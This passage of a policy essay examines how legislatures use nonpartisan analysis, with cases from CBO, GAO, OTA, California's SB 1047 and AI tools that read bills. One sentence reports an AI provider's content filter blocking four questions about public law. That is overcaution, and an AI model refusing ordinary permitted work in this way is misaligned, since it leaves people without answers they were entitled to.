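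Real cases can be harder to sort. OTA's polygraph study seems to have helped Congress decide, while Senator Markey used GAO's report on generative AI to support a bill he had already written. Using analysis to understand a problem is the hardest use to trace because it may not affect any particular vote. Patashnik gives an example from his time as a House aide in the late 1980s. The political scientist Raymond Wolfinger had found that voter turnout was low because people who moved often failed to update their registration, though many people blamed distrust of government. Patashnik credits this research with changing how staff saw the problem and leading to the 1993 law that made registration easier. He took part in these events, so he may overrate the research, but a study of roll-call votes would probably have missed its influence.

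Using analysis to justify a position can also do some good. A sponsor who wants to quote a favourable estimate has a reason to write a bill that will get one. Kevin Esterling, whose work Patashnik and Peck discuss, similarly argues that interest groups spend more on promoting policies that the evidence supports, so members who merely listen to lobbyists will still pass some good laws. One of his cases is the 1990 programme that let companies trade permits for emissions that cause acid rain.

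Sarah Binder replies that members also want to know how a vote will affect their chances of re-election, and that nothing ensures the politically useful vote is also good policy. Her objection seems especially relevant to frontier AI, where the largest companies can afford to lobby for the policies they prefer. Having to argue from evidence does not keep members honest either. A study of congressional debates found that members often made misleading claims about what a bill would do, and dropped them only when repeating them no longer helped politically.

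### What congressional staff report

Interviews with staff are more encouraging than the survey of outside analysts. For *Congressional committees as users of analysis* (1989), Carol Weiss interviewed 83 people who worked for congressional committees and support agencies in the 1980s. She found that committee staff knew about a lot of analysis and used it mainly for political advantage, but also took it seriously as a warning of problems and as guidance on particular issues. They rarely used it to rethink what a problem was.

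Staff also valued information more when they knew its source and understood the source's political motives. This suggests that outside advice from an interested party can be useful if the party discloses its interest. An engineer from an AI laboratory who is open about what her employer wants may help an aide more than a report from an institute whose funding the aide can't trace.

In *Congress and Policy Analysis* (1997), Whiteman found more use of analysis than most earlier researchers had. He followed 92 congressional offices as they sought information on four issues between 1985 and 1987, drawing on 318 interviews, two questionnaires and observation. The support agencies were important sources, and OTA was a very significant one on the issues it had studied. According to Patashnik and Peck, Whiteman found that more than 80 per cent of staff knew about the relevant studies in most issue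 areas.

He also found that legislators' offices knew less about the analysis when their constituents cared more about the issue. Staff then relied on constituents' views and didn't look much further. An official from one of the support agencies told Patashnik and Peck in 2013 that analysts have the most influence in "micro, technical areas where there are no entrenched views." The way a bill counts training computation is probably still such an area, unlike preemption, on which state legislators, technology companies and safety groups have all taken public positions. An analytic office that wants legislators to use its work might therefore do better to start with the counting rule.

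Legislators and their staff can know about a report and think well of it without using it. In the 1990 survey, no congressional staff called OTA "not useful", but they were rating the office, not reporting what they had done with its work. Congress closed OTA five years later. Staff praise is therefore weak evidence that members will fund an office, let alone follow its findings.

Technical training does less than one might expect to change how congressional staff use science. *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking* (Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary legislative staff with scientists and engineers who spent a year as fellows, mostly in members' personal offices. Staff had more trouble using science for open questions than for positions their office already held. They lacked time, contacts and access to the research, and found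 it difficult to read. The fellows had fewer of these problems, so the researchers expected them to use science more on open questions. But the fellows used it mostly to support settled positions, in almost the same proportions as ordinary staff.

This suggests that a few in-house specialists may not change how Congress decides. A specialist can explain what a safety test measured, but the member still assigns the work, and much of it will be speeches and press releases. Specialists on committee staff might be used differently because committees write bills, but the study mainly covered personal offices and does not settle that.

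Analysts who work for Congress also adapt to it. Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* examines how a legislature's structure shapes its experts' strategies. Patashnik and Peck, drawing on his work, write that support agencies have to avoid surprising members or criticising positions that Congress firmly holds. This is prudent for an office that depends on Congress for its budget, but it may lead analysts to say little on the subjects where members most need to hear that they are wrong.

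### Who cites which research

Committee documents provide a larger body of evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025) collected 49,345 congressional committee reports and hearing documents and 191,118 documents from 121 ideological think tanks. They matched the 424,199 scientific references in these documents to a database of published papers.

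The share of documents citing any science rose from less than 20 per cent in 1995 to more than 35 per cent in 2020. Documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees under Republican control. When control of a committee passed from Republicans to Democrats, its documents contained an average of 196 more scientific citations in the next two-year Congress. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as those from right-leaning ones.

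The parties also cited different papers. Among papers that congressional documents cited at least twice, 31.1 per cent were cited under both parties, compared with the 58.7 per cent expected if party made no difference. Different agendas explain only part of this gap. In one comparison, minimum-wage documents from a left-leaning and a right-leaning think tank cited 62 papers between them and had one in common. One document cited work on how the gains and losses from a higher minimum wage are distributed, and the other mostly cited work on lost jobs.

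A legislator who read only one of these documents would find plenty of real research but only part of the answer. This pattern supports the sceptics' claim that people look for evidence to fit their position. It is also the best argument in this literature for a support agency, whose job would be to put both sets of papers in one report.

Some legislators may not use analysis because they distrust its source. Furnas and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 people in and around government, including congressional staff, officials and lobbyists. Among Democrats, 96 per cent at least partially trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with about 64 per cent of Republicans. If an office staffed itself with academic scientists and relied on their reputation, Republicans might trust it less than Democrats from the start.

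The citation counts are a limited measure of what legislators use. Most of the committee documents are hearing transcripts and witnesses' prepared statements, so many of the citations presumably come from witnesses, most of whom the majority party chooses. The counts can't show whether any member listened to them. The study also counts only references to scientific papers, so it would miss a member who changed a bill because of a CRS memorandum or a CBO estimate. Furnas and colleagues tested whether Republican committees instead heard more from witnesses outside universities and research, and found no sign of it, though they call that analysis preliminary.

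In a later paper, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) looked at the papers that both sides cite. Across Congress and the think tanks combined, these made up 6.7 per cent of papers, about half the 14.1 per cent expected if party played no role. For Congress alone, the share was 14.9 per cent, well below the 31.1 per cent in the earlier paper, although both papers describe a minimum of two citations. Furnas and Wang do not explain the difference, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact share.

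Papers that both parties cite tend to be older and much more influential among scientists. They are most common on subjects such as taxation, markets and health costs. Computer science has one of the lowest rates of shared citation, at only 20 to 25 per cent of the expected rate. Most research on frontier AI is too recent to have become as influential as these papers. The data also end before Congress began writing frontier AI bills, so they don't cover how the parties have treated that research since.

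Furnas and Wang found that think tanks' documents received about 37 per cent more citations in other policy documents if they cited research that both sides used, after adjusting for subject, year and other differences. For right-leaning think tanks, the figure was 65 per cent. Better documents may simply cite better research, and the researchers do not claim that citing shared research caused the extra citations.

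### Two experiments

In 2019, Crowley and colleagues tested whether help with research changes what legislators do by randomly assigning 96 congressional offices to two groups. In one group, programme staff asked each office what it wanted to know about child and family policy, found researchers who worked on the subject, and arranged meetings. The researchers then answered questions, wrote briefs or commented on draft bills. The other offices received only research material that was already public.

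Over the next six months, the offices in the trial introduced 405 bills on children and families, 108 of which contained language about research. Offices with access to the researchers were about 23 per cent more likely to introduce a bill containing such language, though they were no more likely to introduce a child and family bill overall. In a survey, they also rated research about 7 per cent more highly as a way of understanding issues. Their ratings of its value for making decisions or justifying positions didn't differ clearly from the other group's.

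This trial is probably the best evidence that outside help can change what a congressional office writes. But its definition of research language was broad and included calls for new studies, so a bill ordering an agency to study screen time could count even if its sponsor had read nothing on the subject. The trial did not measure whether the evidence was sound, whether the bills passed or how anyone voted.

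The programme's designers also tested it themselves. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024) mentions an independent study in which observers found that the offices valued working directly with researchers and planned to continue. This finding is reassuring about the programme's reception but adds no evidence about the bills.

The other experiment tested a cheaper method on many more people. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023, *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*) randomly assigned 3,034 state legislators on health committees to receive up to 75 emails over about a year. The emails contained short fact sheets from researchers who offered to answer questions. Another 1,016 legislators received no emails.

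Legislators who got the emails wrote 24 per cent more social media posts about COVID-19 that used research language. Scott and colleagues estimate that this amounts to 789 extra posts over 16 months, or roughly one for every four legislators who received the emails. Posts that mentioned data or statistical analysis rose by 67 per cent, while posts about creating or sharing new knowledge fell by about 69 per cent. (The abstract says 31 per cent, apparently a misreading of a ratio of 0.31.) Nobody checked whether the posts were accurate. Because posts address the public, the experiment tests how legislators justify their positions more than how they make decisions.

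Both experiments began with subjects legislators had said they cared about. The fourteen-day replies under H.R. 10946 would be similar, because they would answer questions members had asked. An unrequested report on distillation might have less effect, even if it were more important.

### Where research drops out in California

Interviews by Ashtari and colleagues help explain how legislators can ignore analysis from analysts they trust. People in and around the California legislature said that nonpartisan research mattered mostly in the policy committees, where members first examine a bill in detail. After that, members asked how the bill would affect their districts, who opposed it, and how a yes or no vote would hurt them politically.

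Committee chairs can decide which bills to hear and recommend how members should vote. Party leaders can cut the office funding of members who defy them. One interviewee said that when Republicans proposed witnesses with a competing view for an informational hearing, Democrats cancelled the hearing. Under such pressure, an aide may read the research and agree with it, yet advise her boss to vote the other way.

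California's Health Benefits Review Program is valuable partly because its reports reach members before much of this happens. But the interviews cover how people regard the program, not how many votes or amendments resulted from its findings. The "accepted baseline" it provides may improve the debate without changing the outcome.

### When a number may have changed a bill

Cost estimates are the most plausible exception to the sceptics' account. But only 30 per cent of the analysts in Patashnik and Peck's survey thought a bill's cost had a lot of influence on a typical member, while 82 per cent thought support from major interest groups did. A score may have more effect on the people writing the bill. One analyst told Patashnik and Peck that draft estimates cause committee staff to reconsider their approach, and that the public seldom sees this.

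The 1994 fight over President Clinton's health plan is the best-known older case. The administration claimed that the plan would save money and that payments through new regional insurance bodies, called health alliances, were private and did not belong in the federal budget. CBO disagreed on both points. Its ruling on the alliances let opponents describe the plan as a vast expansion of government, which some political analysts think helped defeat it. The plan also faced powerful opposition from the insurance industry and divided the president's own party, so it might well have failed even with a more favorable estimate.

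The sponsors of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 wrote it with CBO's methods in mind. President Obama had told Congress that his plan would cost about $900 billion over ten years and would not add to the deficit. The main insurance subsidies began only in 2014, so the ten-year estimate did not include a full decade of their cost. The law also created CLASS, a voluntary long-term care insurance programme that would have collected premiums for five years before paying benefits. CBO therefore counted about $70 billion in savings over the decade, but warned that the programme would add to deficits later. The administration abandoned CLASS in 2011 because it could not make the programme financially viable.

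In its last estimate before the House vote, CBO projected that the health legislation would reduce deficits by $143 billion over ten years. It passed without any Republican votes. Whether a health law passed and who supported it depended on politics, but the estimate affected what was in the law, sometimes for the worse. Sponsors of an AI bill would also be tempted to write it to get a good compute score. They could choose a threshold that looked modest in the year of the estimate but covered many more companies just after the forecast period ended.

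In 2017 Republicans tried to repeal much of the 2010 health care law. In March CBO estimated that the House bill would leave 24 million more people uninsured by 2026, and House leaders cancelled a planned vote eleven days later. Some moderate Republicans were probably alarmed by the number, but many conservatives opposed the bill because it kept too much of the 2010 law, so the coverage estimate is unlikely to have been their reason. In May the House passed an amended version by 217 votes to 213 without waiting for a new estimate. CBO later estimated that this version would leave 23 million more people uninsured.

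The last attempt in the Senate failed that July by 49 votes to 51, with three Republicans voting against it. One of them, Susan Collins, had cited CBO's analysis when she opposed an earlier version. Another, John McCain, objected to the way his party had drafted the bill and rushed it to a vote. The vote was close enough that the estimates could have changed the outcome, but so could many other factors.

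The clearest effect came later that year, when Congress was writing a tax law that could add no more than $1.5 trillion to deficits over ten years under its budget plan. CBO estimated that ending the penalty for people without health insurance would save $338 billion and leave 13 million more people uninsured by 2027. Congress reduced the penalty to zero in the tax law and used the estimated saving to fit more tax cuts under the limit. No rule attached any consequence to the increase in uninsured people.

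A compute and cost estimate would usually be in the position of the second figure, because no budget rule would depend on it.

### SB 1047 in the appropriations committee

California's SB 1047 is the closest thing to a test of this question on a frontier AI bill. On 15 August 2024, the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved it with major amendments. The committee's formal job is to consider what a bill would cost the state. Bills above a low cost threshold go to the "suspense file", and the committee announces decisions on hundreds of them at a single hearing, with little or no public debate.

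One amendment fitted that job well because it removed a proposed state office, the Frontier Model Division, which would have needed staff and money. Other amendments had little to do with the state's budget. They limited the attorney general's power to sue a developer before any harm had occurred, removed a criminal penalty for false statements, and required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe.

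The sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, said the changes addressed core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. Anthropic had written to him in July asking for several of them, including the removal of the new division. Negotiation with the industry explains all the main amendments, while the cost estimate explains at most one. The fiscal committee mattered because it was a convenient place to make a deal and didn't have to explain the deal in public. The governor vetoed the amended bill in September.

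Someone who knew only the committee's name and that an expensive new office had been removed might mistakenly count this as a success for fiscal analysis. It is easy to make the same mistake with many of the cases that advocates for support agencies collect. To avoid it, a researcher would need to read the drafts, letters and estimates in chronological order, and ideally ask staff what they would have done without the analysis.

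### Which products get used

The evidence is uneven, but it suggests that different people use different products at different stages.

| Product | Main users | When it matters most | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft cost figures | Committee staff and sponsors | While they can still rewrite the bill | Analysts' accounts |
| Published score | Party leaders, sponsors and opponents | Shortly before a floor vote | A few large, well-documented bills |
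| Technical advice | Staff working on narrow questions | During drafting | Interviews and one trial |
| Long reports | Committee aides | Before members take positions | Interviews, surveys of staff and selected cases |
| Academic papers | Witnesses, think tanks and staff | In hearings and debate | Counts of citations |

CBO produces both scores and longer studies. Patashnik and Peck conclude that the scores are highly consequential, while the studies have a more limited effect. According to a history of the office that they cite, the studies can't make Congress do something it doesn't want to do, but they can sometimes improve a law it is ready to pass. The difference is probably due to timing and the rules, because a bill has trouble reaching the floor without a score but can pass without anyone reading a study. Reputation can't explain the difference, since the same office writes both.

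Timing also affects whether legislators use reports. GAO's *Use of Policy Information and Analysis in the Congress* (1981) found that decision-makers had used analysis when they knew about it at the time of the decision. An office can easily publish too late. CBO published its estimate for the AI model theft bill 36 days after the committee had approved it. Unless the committee had seen an informal figure earlier, the estimate came too late to affect its vote.

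Some of the most effective analysis has its effect before legislators vote. One analyst told Patashnik and Peck that CBO had found problems with a ground combat vehicle the Pentagon was developing, and that the Pentagon scaled the project back before most members of Congress knew about it. Experiments with welfare-to-work programmes helped create the conditions for a 1988 welfare law, although the research was not decisive in committee or on the floor. Sceptics who look only at votes will therefore underestimate the influence of analysis.

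R. Kent Weaver, a political scientist, has suggested that GAO examine whether agencies could carry out major bills, just as CBO estimates what those bills would cost. For the FRONTIER Act, GAO might examine whether a new Under Secretary could write three sets of rules in 180 days. Patashnik and Peck wonder whether Congress would pay attention to such analysis. Congress would be more likely to do so if a bill needed the analysis to reach the floor.

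None of the studies described here on how legislators use evidence examines frontier AI bills. GAO has counted the draft AI bills its experts commented on, but not how many sponsors changed the text afterwards. CRS memoranda and CBO's early figures are confidential. The FRONTIER Act has gone through three versions since June 2026, but the public record doesn't show whether each change came from nonpartisan analysts, companies or the sponsors.

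A support agency could start to fill this gap at little expense. If more offices asked for help with AI bills than its staff could serve, it could choose among them by lot, as Crowley and colleagues did, and researchers could then compare the bills from both groups. They would need a better measure than whether a bill mentions research, such as whether its definition of a frontier model makes clear how to count a teacher model, and whether its sponsors changed that definition after hearing from the analysts. Offices might agree to share their drafts if the researchers promised not to publish anything until the Congress had ended.

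## Whether analysts can see inside frontier AI and answer in time

An office that every legislator trusts could still publish too late, or know too little about the models to say anything useful. Both problems are worse than usual with frontier AI, because the technology changes quickly and private companies hold most of the evidence about it.

### How long the studies take

GAO's assessment of generative AI's effects took about 17 months, close to OTA's average of 18. According to GAO's *Federal Use of Generative AI*, a review of how federal agencies use the technology began in June 2024 and ended in 2025. Even GAO's two-page Spotlights take three months.

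The German parliament got a paper of about 90 pages on ChatGPT ten weeks after asking for it. TAB's *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems* (2023) records that the Bundestag's research committee requested the study from TAB, its technology assessment office, on 10 February 2023. The committee allowed two months and published the result on 21 April. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the paper came out less than five months after the release, not six months as Transformer reports.

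TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* (2023) explains how language models developed and what they can and can't do. It then covers possible uses in business, health, public communication and law, and risks such as misuse, discrimination and a loss of trust in information. The committee discussed it with outside experts at a public hearing five days after publication. The German government offered less, saying in a reply to members' questions, which the Deutscher Bundestag printed, that the evidence did not yet allow a conclusive assessment of ChatGPT's opportunities and risks.

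TAB could move quickly partly because it already had a project on AI in education, which the study joined. It also attempted less than OTA or GAO usually did. Albrecht (2023) explains in *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* that the paper focuses more on finding the right questions than on concrete policy options because the field is so young and fast-moving. Members therefore got a good introduction in ten weeks, but not the comparison of options that someone drafting a law would need. Even on that short schedule, OpenAI released GPT-4 about halfway through the work.

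TAB cites this experience as one reason it adopted a short format, TA-Kompakt, for urgent subjects. The next short study, on nuclear fusion, began in December 2023 and was due in March 2024. TAB still writes long reports, and in 2023 it published five totaling 1,000 pages.

### What changes while analysts write

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, found that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. If task length doubles every four months, then over a study of *m* months:

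growth = 2^(*m* ÷ 4)

An 18-month study allows 4.5 doublings, which is growth of about 22-fold.

| Product | Time taken | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Reply under H.R. 10946 | 14 days | 1.1-fold |
| German study of ChatGPT | 10 weeks | 1.5-fold |
| GAO Spotlight | 3 months | 1.7-fold |
| GAO assessment of generative AI | 17 months | 19-fold |
| Average OTA study | 18 months | 22-fold |

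At that rate, if the best model could complete a two-hour task when an OTA-style study began, the best model when the study came out could complete a 45-hour task. If GAO's current assessment of AI in cybersecurity takes as long as its generative AI assessment did, it will appear in October 2027. By then, anything GAO wrote early on about what attackers can do will probably be badly out of date.

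These growth figures are rough. Over 18 months, METR's slower rate gives about 7-fold growth and its faster rate about 70-fold. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models have reached that range. The tasks are mostly software work, so a longer time horizon doesn't show that a model has improved as much at other work, such as helping to design a pathogen. A model that completes a task only half the time is also a poor replacement for a person who does it reliably.

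Other findings last much longer. Albrecht's 2023 warning about automation bias, the human tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically, still applies. He also warned that readers would struggle to check ChatGPT's answers because it gave no sources, but that detail is dated now that many chatbots link to them. Officials at 10 of the 12 agencies in GAO's review said existing federal policy, such as rules on data privacy, could be an obstacle to using generative AI. That finding remains useful until those policies change, even as new models appear.

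Some questions about a frontier AI law change little over time, such as who may demand a company's records, whether an auditor can be independent of the company that pays it, and how to count a teacher model's computation. An office could analyze these once in a main report and put its findings on capability in a dated supplement that it revises every three months. The main report would still depend partly on how fast models improve. Checking a safety plan every six months may be adequate if models improve slowly and inadequate if they can do four times as much by the next check. The main report should therefore state how fast it assumes models will improve, so that readers can tell when an option no longer fits.

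Waiting for the technology to settle would not solve the problem. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, cite the dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980, in which governments can change a technology's course early on, before they know its effects, but find change expensive by the time they do.

### What analysts can demand to see

GAO has a legal right to most federal agencies' records. If an agency refuses, the Comptroller General can make a formal demand, report the refusal to Congress and eventually sue, with exceptions for some intelligence records and for records that another statute protects. GAO has rarely sued. In 2002 it sued Vice President Cheney for records of his energy task force's meetings with outsiders, including energy companies. It lost because the judge held that the Comptroller General had no standing to sue. Congress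 passed a law in 2017 to strengthen GAO's position in future cases.

GAO has much less power over companies than over federal agencies. It can subpoena a private company's records only if another law already gives it access to them or the company has agreed to provide them. Many federal contracts let GAO examine the contractor's records about that contract. An AI developer that sells a chatbot to the Defense Department might therefore have to show GAO how it calculated the price, but not the safety tests on a model it hasn't released.

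CBO can require agencies to supply the data it needs, unless disclosure would break the law, but it can't compel a company to answer. When a trade group tells CBO that verification will cost $50 million a year, CBO can ask for the calculation and treat the figure sceptically if the group declines to share it.

OTA had the strongest formal power over companies. The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 lets a majority of the office's congressional board subpoena witnesses and documents. The parties have equal numbers on the board, so a subpoena would need support from both. The act also forbids the office to operate laboratories or test facilities. H.R. 10946 would amend the act, so unless the bill changes these clauses, the new office could subpoena a developer's test results but would have to pay someone else to repeat the tests.

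Analysts can learn a good deal without any of these powers. In October 2024, GAO published an assessment of how companies commonly develop generative AI models, how they test them for vulnerabilities, and what those tests can miss. A member can use such a study to decide which questions to ask about a developer, but not to determine whether that developer did the tests properly.

State laws have begun to require AI developers to disclose more. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of its catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and large ones must also send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally.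 New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours.

The public will see only part of this. Under SB 53, a developer can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and keep the full version for five years. The incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the emergency office will send the legislature a yearly summary without company names, and it may also pass on individual reports. An analyst for a California committee could ask its chair to request a particular report, but an analyst in Washington has no comparable claim on the state. California's law also doesn't require developers to publish how much computation they used, the first number anyone would need to score a bill.

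Congress's analysts could get this material most easily if companies had to report it to a federal agency, as the FRONTIER Act would require, because GAO could then request it from the agency. However, the Commerce Department might cite the promise of confidentiality in H.R. 9363 to refuse GAO. One sentence in that bill could prevent this by stating that GAO may see the information and must keep it confidential, as it already must with other protected agency records.

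### Software that reads bills

Analysts also have more to read than they can manage. State legislators introduced 1,346 bills governing AI in the first part of 2026, according to Transformer. Carvão and colleagues say many policymakers and analysts already use commercial chatbots to interpret and even score AI bills. In 2026, researchers published three attempts to do this more systematically, each automating a different part of the work.

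Finding the relevant text is the most modest task. In *AI-Voyager*, Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches 3,653 versions of policy documents, drafts an answer, and checks each statement against the passage it cites. The collection has 278,021 pages, which would take one person more than four working years to read at two minutes a page.

Gaikwad and colleagues tested the search on 360 questions, some of which required it to find the right bills first. Four triggered the AI provider's content filter. On the other 356, the system's top 15 passages contained an average of 83.0 per cent of the relevant evidence, compared with 80.5 per cent for the best conventional search. When the system could search only once, the figure fell to 73.7 per cent. On a separate set of legal questions that used a small, fixed collection of documents, it found 99.1 per cent.

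Missing 17 per cent of the evidence may not matter in a general briefing, but it matters a great deal if a missed passage contains an exemption. These figures also measure only whether the system found the right passages, not whether it answered correctly.

Carvão and colleagues built an instrument that measures how strongly a policy emphasises five subjects: safety, national security, civil rights, competition and industrial policy. It divides the text into 200-word pieces and measures how close each is in meaning to 31 written definitions. The researchers developed it with 91 model policies and 24 expert interviews, then tried it on 883 more documents. For 73 of the 91 model policies, the highest score was in the category the researchers had assigned.

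The scores are harder to trust. The AI provisions of an American defence law scored 49.3 out of 100 for competition, almost as high as the EU's Digital Markets Act, which scored 50.3 and is one of the world's main competition laws for technology companies. The 20 model policies on safety scored slightly higher on average for national security than for safety. Carvão and colleagues regard such overlap between topics as a real feature of AI policy, and in cybersecurity it probably is. But they also acknowledge that their method tends to compress scores into a narrow range, which seems a better explanation for the defence law's score.

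Commercial chatbots had the opposite fault, often scoring a bill's main theme high and everything else close to zero. Their scores also differed from one another. With the same instructions and text, the defence provisions scored 71.3 for national security with Gemini 3 Pro and 38.75 with DeepSeek-V3.2.

Even if its scores for emphasis were perfect, the instrument wouldn't show whether a provision promotes something, restricts it or exempts someone from it. A bill that requires outside audits and a bill that bars states from requiring them could both score highly for audits, although a member would need to know that difference first.

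Prediction is the most ambitious use. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can predict if a measure will pass, which of 34 kinds of people and organisations it will affect, and whether each will gain or lose. It contains 1,233 laws, bills and other policies, and the main tests use cases from 679 that people labelled. The researchers trained their models on measures from before 2024 and tested them on later ones.

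They score predictions of passage by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct predictions for measures that passed and the share for those that failed, so guessing gets 0.5. Simple accuracy would mislead because only 14 of the 558 AI-related bills they counted in Congress since 2015 have become law. Someone who always predicted failure would so far have been right about 97 per cent of the time.

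| Information used | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Which jurisdiction the measure came from | 0.86 |
| The text of the bill | 0.80 |
| The text and earlier events | 0.89 |
| The text and simulated negotiations | 0.96 (contaminated) |

A model given the bill's text did worse than a rule based only on where the bill came from. Le and colleagues don't rely on the 0.96, because information about the outcomes may have leaked into that test. They could find only three measures that had failed too recently for the main model to have learned the result in training. As a much better test, they have recorded 68 predictions about pending measures and will check them after this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

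The results on who gains and loses from a policy are mixed. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a large model without special training scored 0.77 for the direction of a policy's effect. A small model improved from 0.60 to 0.72 after training on past cases, but it was tested on a different set, so the figures don't show which approach is better. The small model's highest score, 0.85, comes from a test where another AI system wrote some of the labels. Identifying who a policy affects was harder, with a best score of 0.62.

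In one simulation, Nvidia and Microsoft proposed a partnership to supply a national AI research programme. In reality, they and four other companies each made separate commitments to the government. The system also works only from public records, so it would have missed any private bargaining behind the 2024 amendments to SB 1047.

### Where it could help, and what it would risk

A search tool like AI-Voyager could help a small staff a good deal. Suppose a member asks how three states define a frontier developer and whether the latest federal draft would override them. The software could collect the definitions in seconds and show which words changed between drafts. The analyst would then read the cited sections in full, look for exemptions the search had missed, and spend most of her time on the legal question. Much of a long study goes to interviews, outside review, and waiting for agency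 records, which the software can't shorten.

The German study's warning about automation bias applies here. Gaikwad and colleagues watched 24 people aged 18 to 24 use AI-Voyager on two AI bills. Participants asked good practical questions, such as what happens to a chatbot user's data after a 60-day retention period, but they seldom opened the citations. One described them as a way to "cross-check and cross-verify the sources", then admitted to not having checked any. Professional analysts should be more careful, but with a fourteen-day deadline they would also be tempted to skip checking the citations.

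An office that analyses AI would also depend on the companies it writes about. AI-Voyager runs on OpenAI's models, and its AI provider's filter blocked the four questions even though they were about public law. If an office used such a service to study the FRONTIER Act, a company the bill would regulate might affect what the analysts could ask. That company could also read members' confidential questions and unpublished drafts unless the office's contract prevented it. Even an unbiased analysis would be hard to defend if a member found out that OpenAI's model had drafted the section on audit costs.

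Running a downloadable model on the office's own computers would keep the questions private and prevent a vendor from changing the model mid-study. The model that Le and colleagues trained is downloadable and has only 7 billion parameters, but it comes from Alibaba, and the instrument that Carvão and colleagues built uses a model from Tencent. A congressional office would probably have to find an American or European substitute before some members would accept the results.

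CRS is well placed to test such a tool because it has years of confidential memoranda whose answers its specialists have checked. It could run old questions through a model on its own machines, with only the documents available at the time, and count how often the model missed a provision that changed the answer. If the model did well on preemption questions but badly on cost estimates, CRS could use it for the first and not the second.

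## Whether a neutral office can survive politically

An office can answer quickly and accurately and still lose its funding, because the members it advises also set its budget. Congress closed OTA in 1995 by ending its funding, and in 2025 a House committee voted to cut GAO's budget almost in half.

### How OTA closed

In 1993 a few newly elected conservatives tried to end OTA's funding and failed, according to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress* (2005). A year later the Republicans won both chambers with a platform that promised to cut House committee staff by a third. In April 1995 David Mason of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told House appropriators that OTA did "good work and useful work". Graves and Schuman recount that he still wanted Congress to abolish it, because abolishing it would give Republicans the moral authority for larger cuts elsewhere.

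Amo Houghton, a New York Republican in line to chair OTA's board, led the effort to save it. He proposed moving most of its analysts to the Congressional Research Service (CRS) with a budget of $15 million instead of $22 million, and the House agreed. (CRS's *The Office of Technology Assessment* says his amendment failed, but it also quotes a Senate committee report that says the House adopted it.) In the Senate, the Democrat Ernest Hollings offered an amendment to keep the office, but senators voted 54 to 45 on 20 July to set the amendment aside. Negotiators from the two chambers then dropped the House's compromise too. COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reports that they agreed with Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat, that OTA was "a luxury".

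OTA's staff spent the last weeks finishing reports while they packed. The director expected to publish 60 to 65 reports that year, compared with about 50 normally (Leary, 1995, *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*).

### Why Congress chose OTA

Graves and Schuman think OTA's closure was mainly symbolic. Between 1994 and 1996, House committees also lost a third of their staff, GAO a fifth and CRS about an eighth. But CBO, which had 218 staff in 1994, about as many as OTA, had no lasting cuts. Symbolism explains why Republicans wanted to close an agency, but not why they chose OTA over CBO.

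They said the office duplicated other agencies' work. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, said that CRS and GAO could do the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye, a Democrat, replied that GAO employed auditors rather than scientists, and that both agencies probably faced cuts of their own. GAO did not publish its first technology assessment until 2002, which supports Inouye's argument.

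Republicans also suspected OTA of bias, mainly because of its work on missile defence. In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system to shoot down nuclear missiles. In April 1984, OTA published a background paper by Ashton Carter, a physicist working under contract. He concluded that the system was too unlikely to succeed to be a basis for public expectations or government policy. The Defense Department said the paper contained errors and asked OTA to withdraw it.

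In *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, a Heritage Foundation critique, Warner (1984) objected to how OTA had produced one of its studies. The study cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 that the director could spend without the board's approval. The board never approved the study and received it only a day before a senator released it. The study also lacked the usual advisory panel. Even so, OTA's director read long passages of it to a Senate committee, which made one contractor's opinion look like the office's own.

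Warner's complaint about the process was fair, but OTA's later work supported much of Carter's conclusion. In 1985 OTA published a fuller and more cautious report that still offered supporters of missile defence little hope. In 1988 it concluded that the system could stop at best "a modest fraction" of incoming Soviet missiles. Senator Jesse Helms responded that OTA was "obsessed" with proving the programme wrong.

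Many Republicans still resented these reports in 1995, according to The New Atlantis, though they rarely admitted it in public. The timing makes this a weak explanation by itself, because OTA's budget grew from $14.8 million in 1984 to more than $21 million in 1995. Republican senators Ted Stevens and Chuck Grassley also defended the office. Unlike most of their colleagues, they had served on its board and seen how it worked.

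Most members had little contact with OTA because only its board, its director and committee leaders could start a full study. "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one," its former director John Gibbons told Leary. Even so, the House voted to keep OTA's functions, and Hollings's amendment would have survived if five senators had changed sides.

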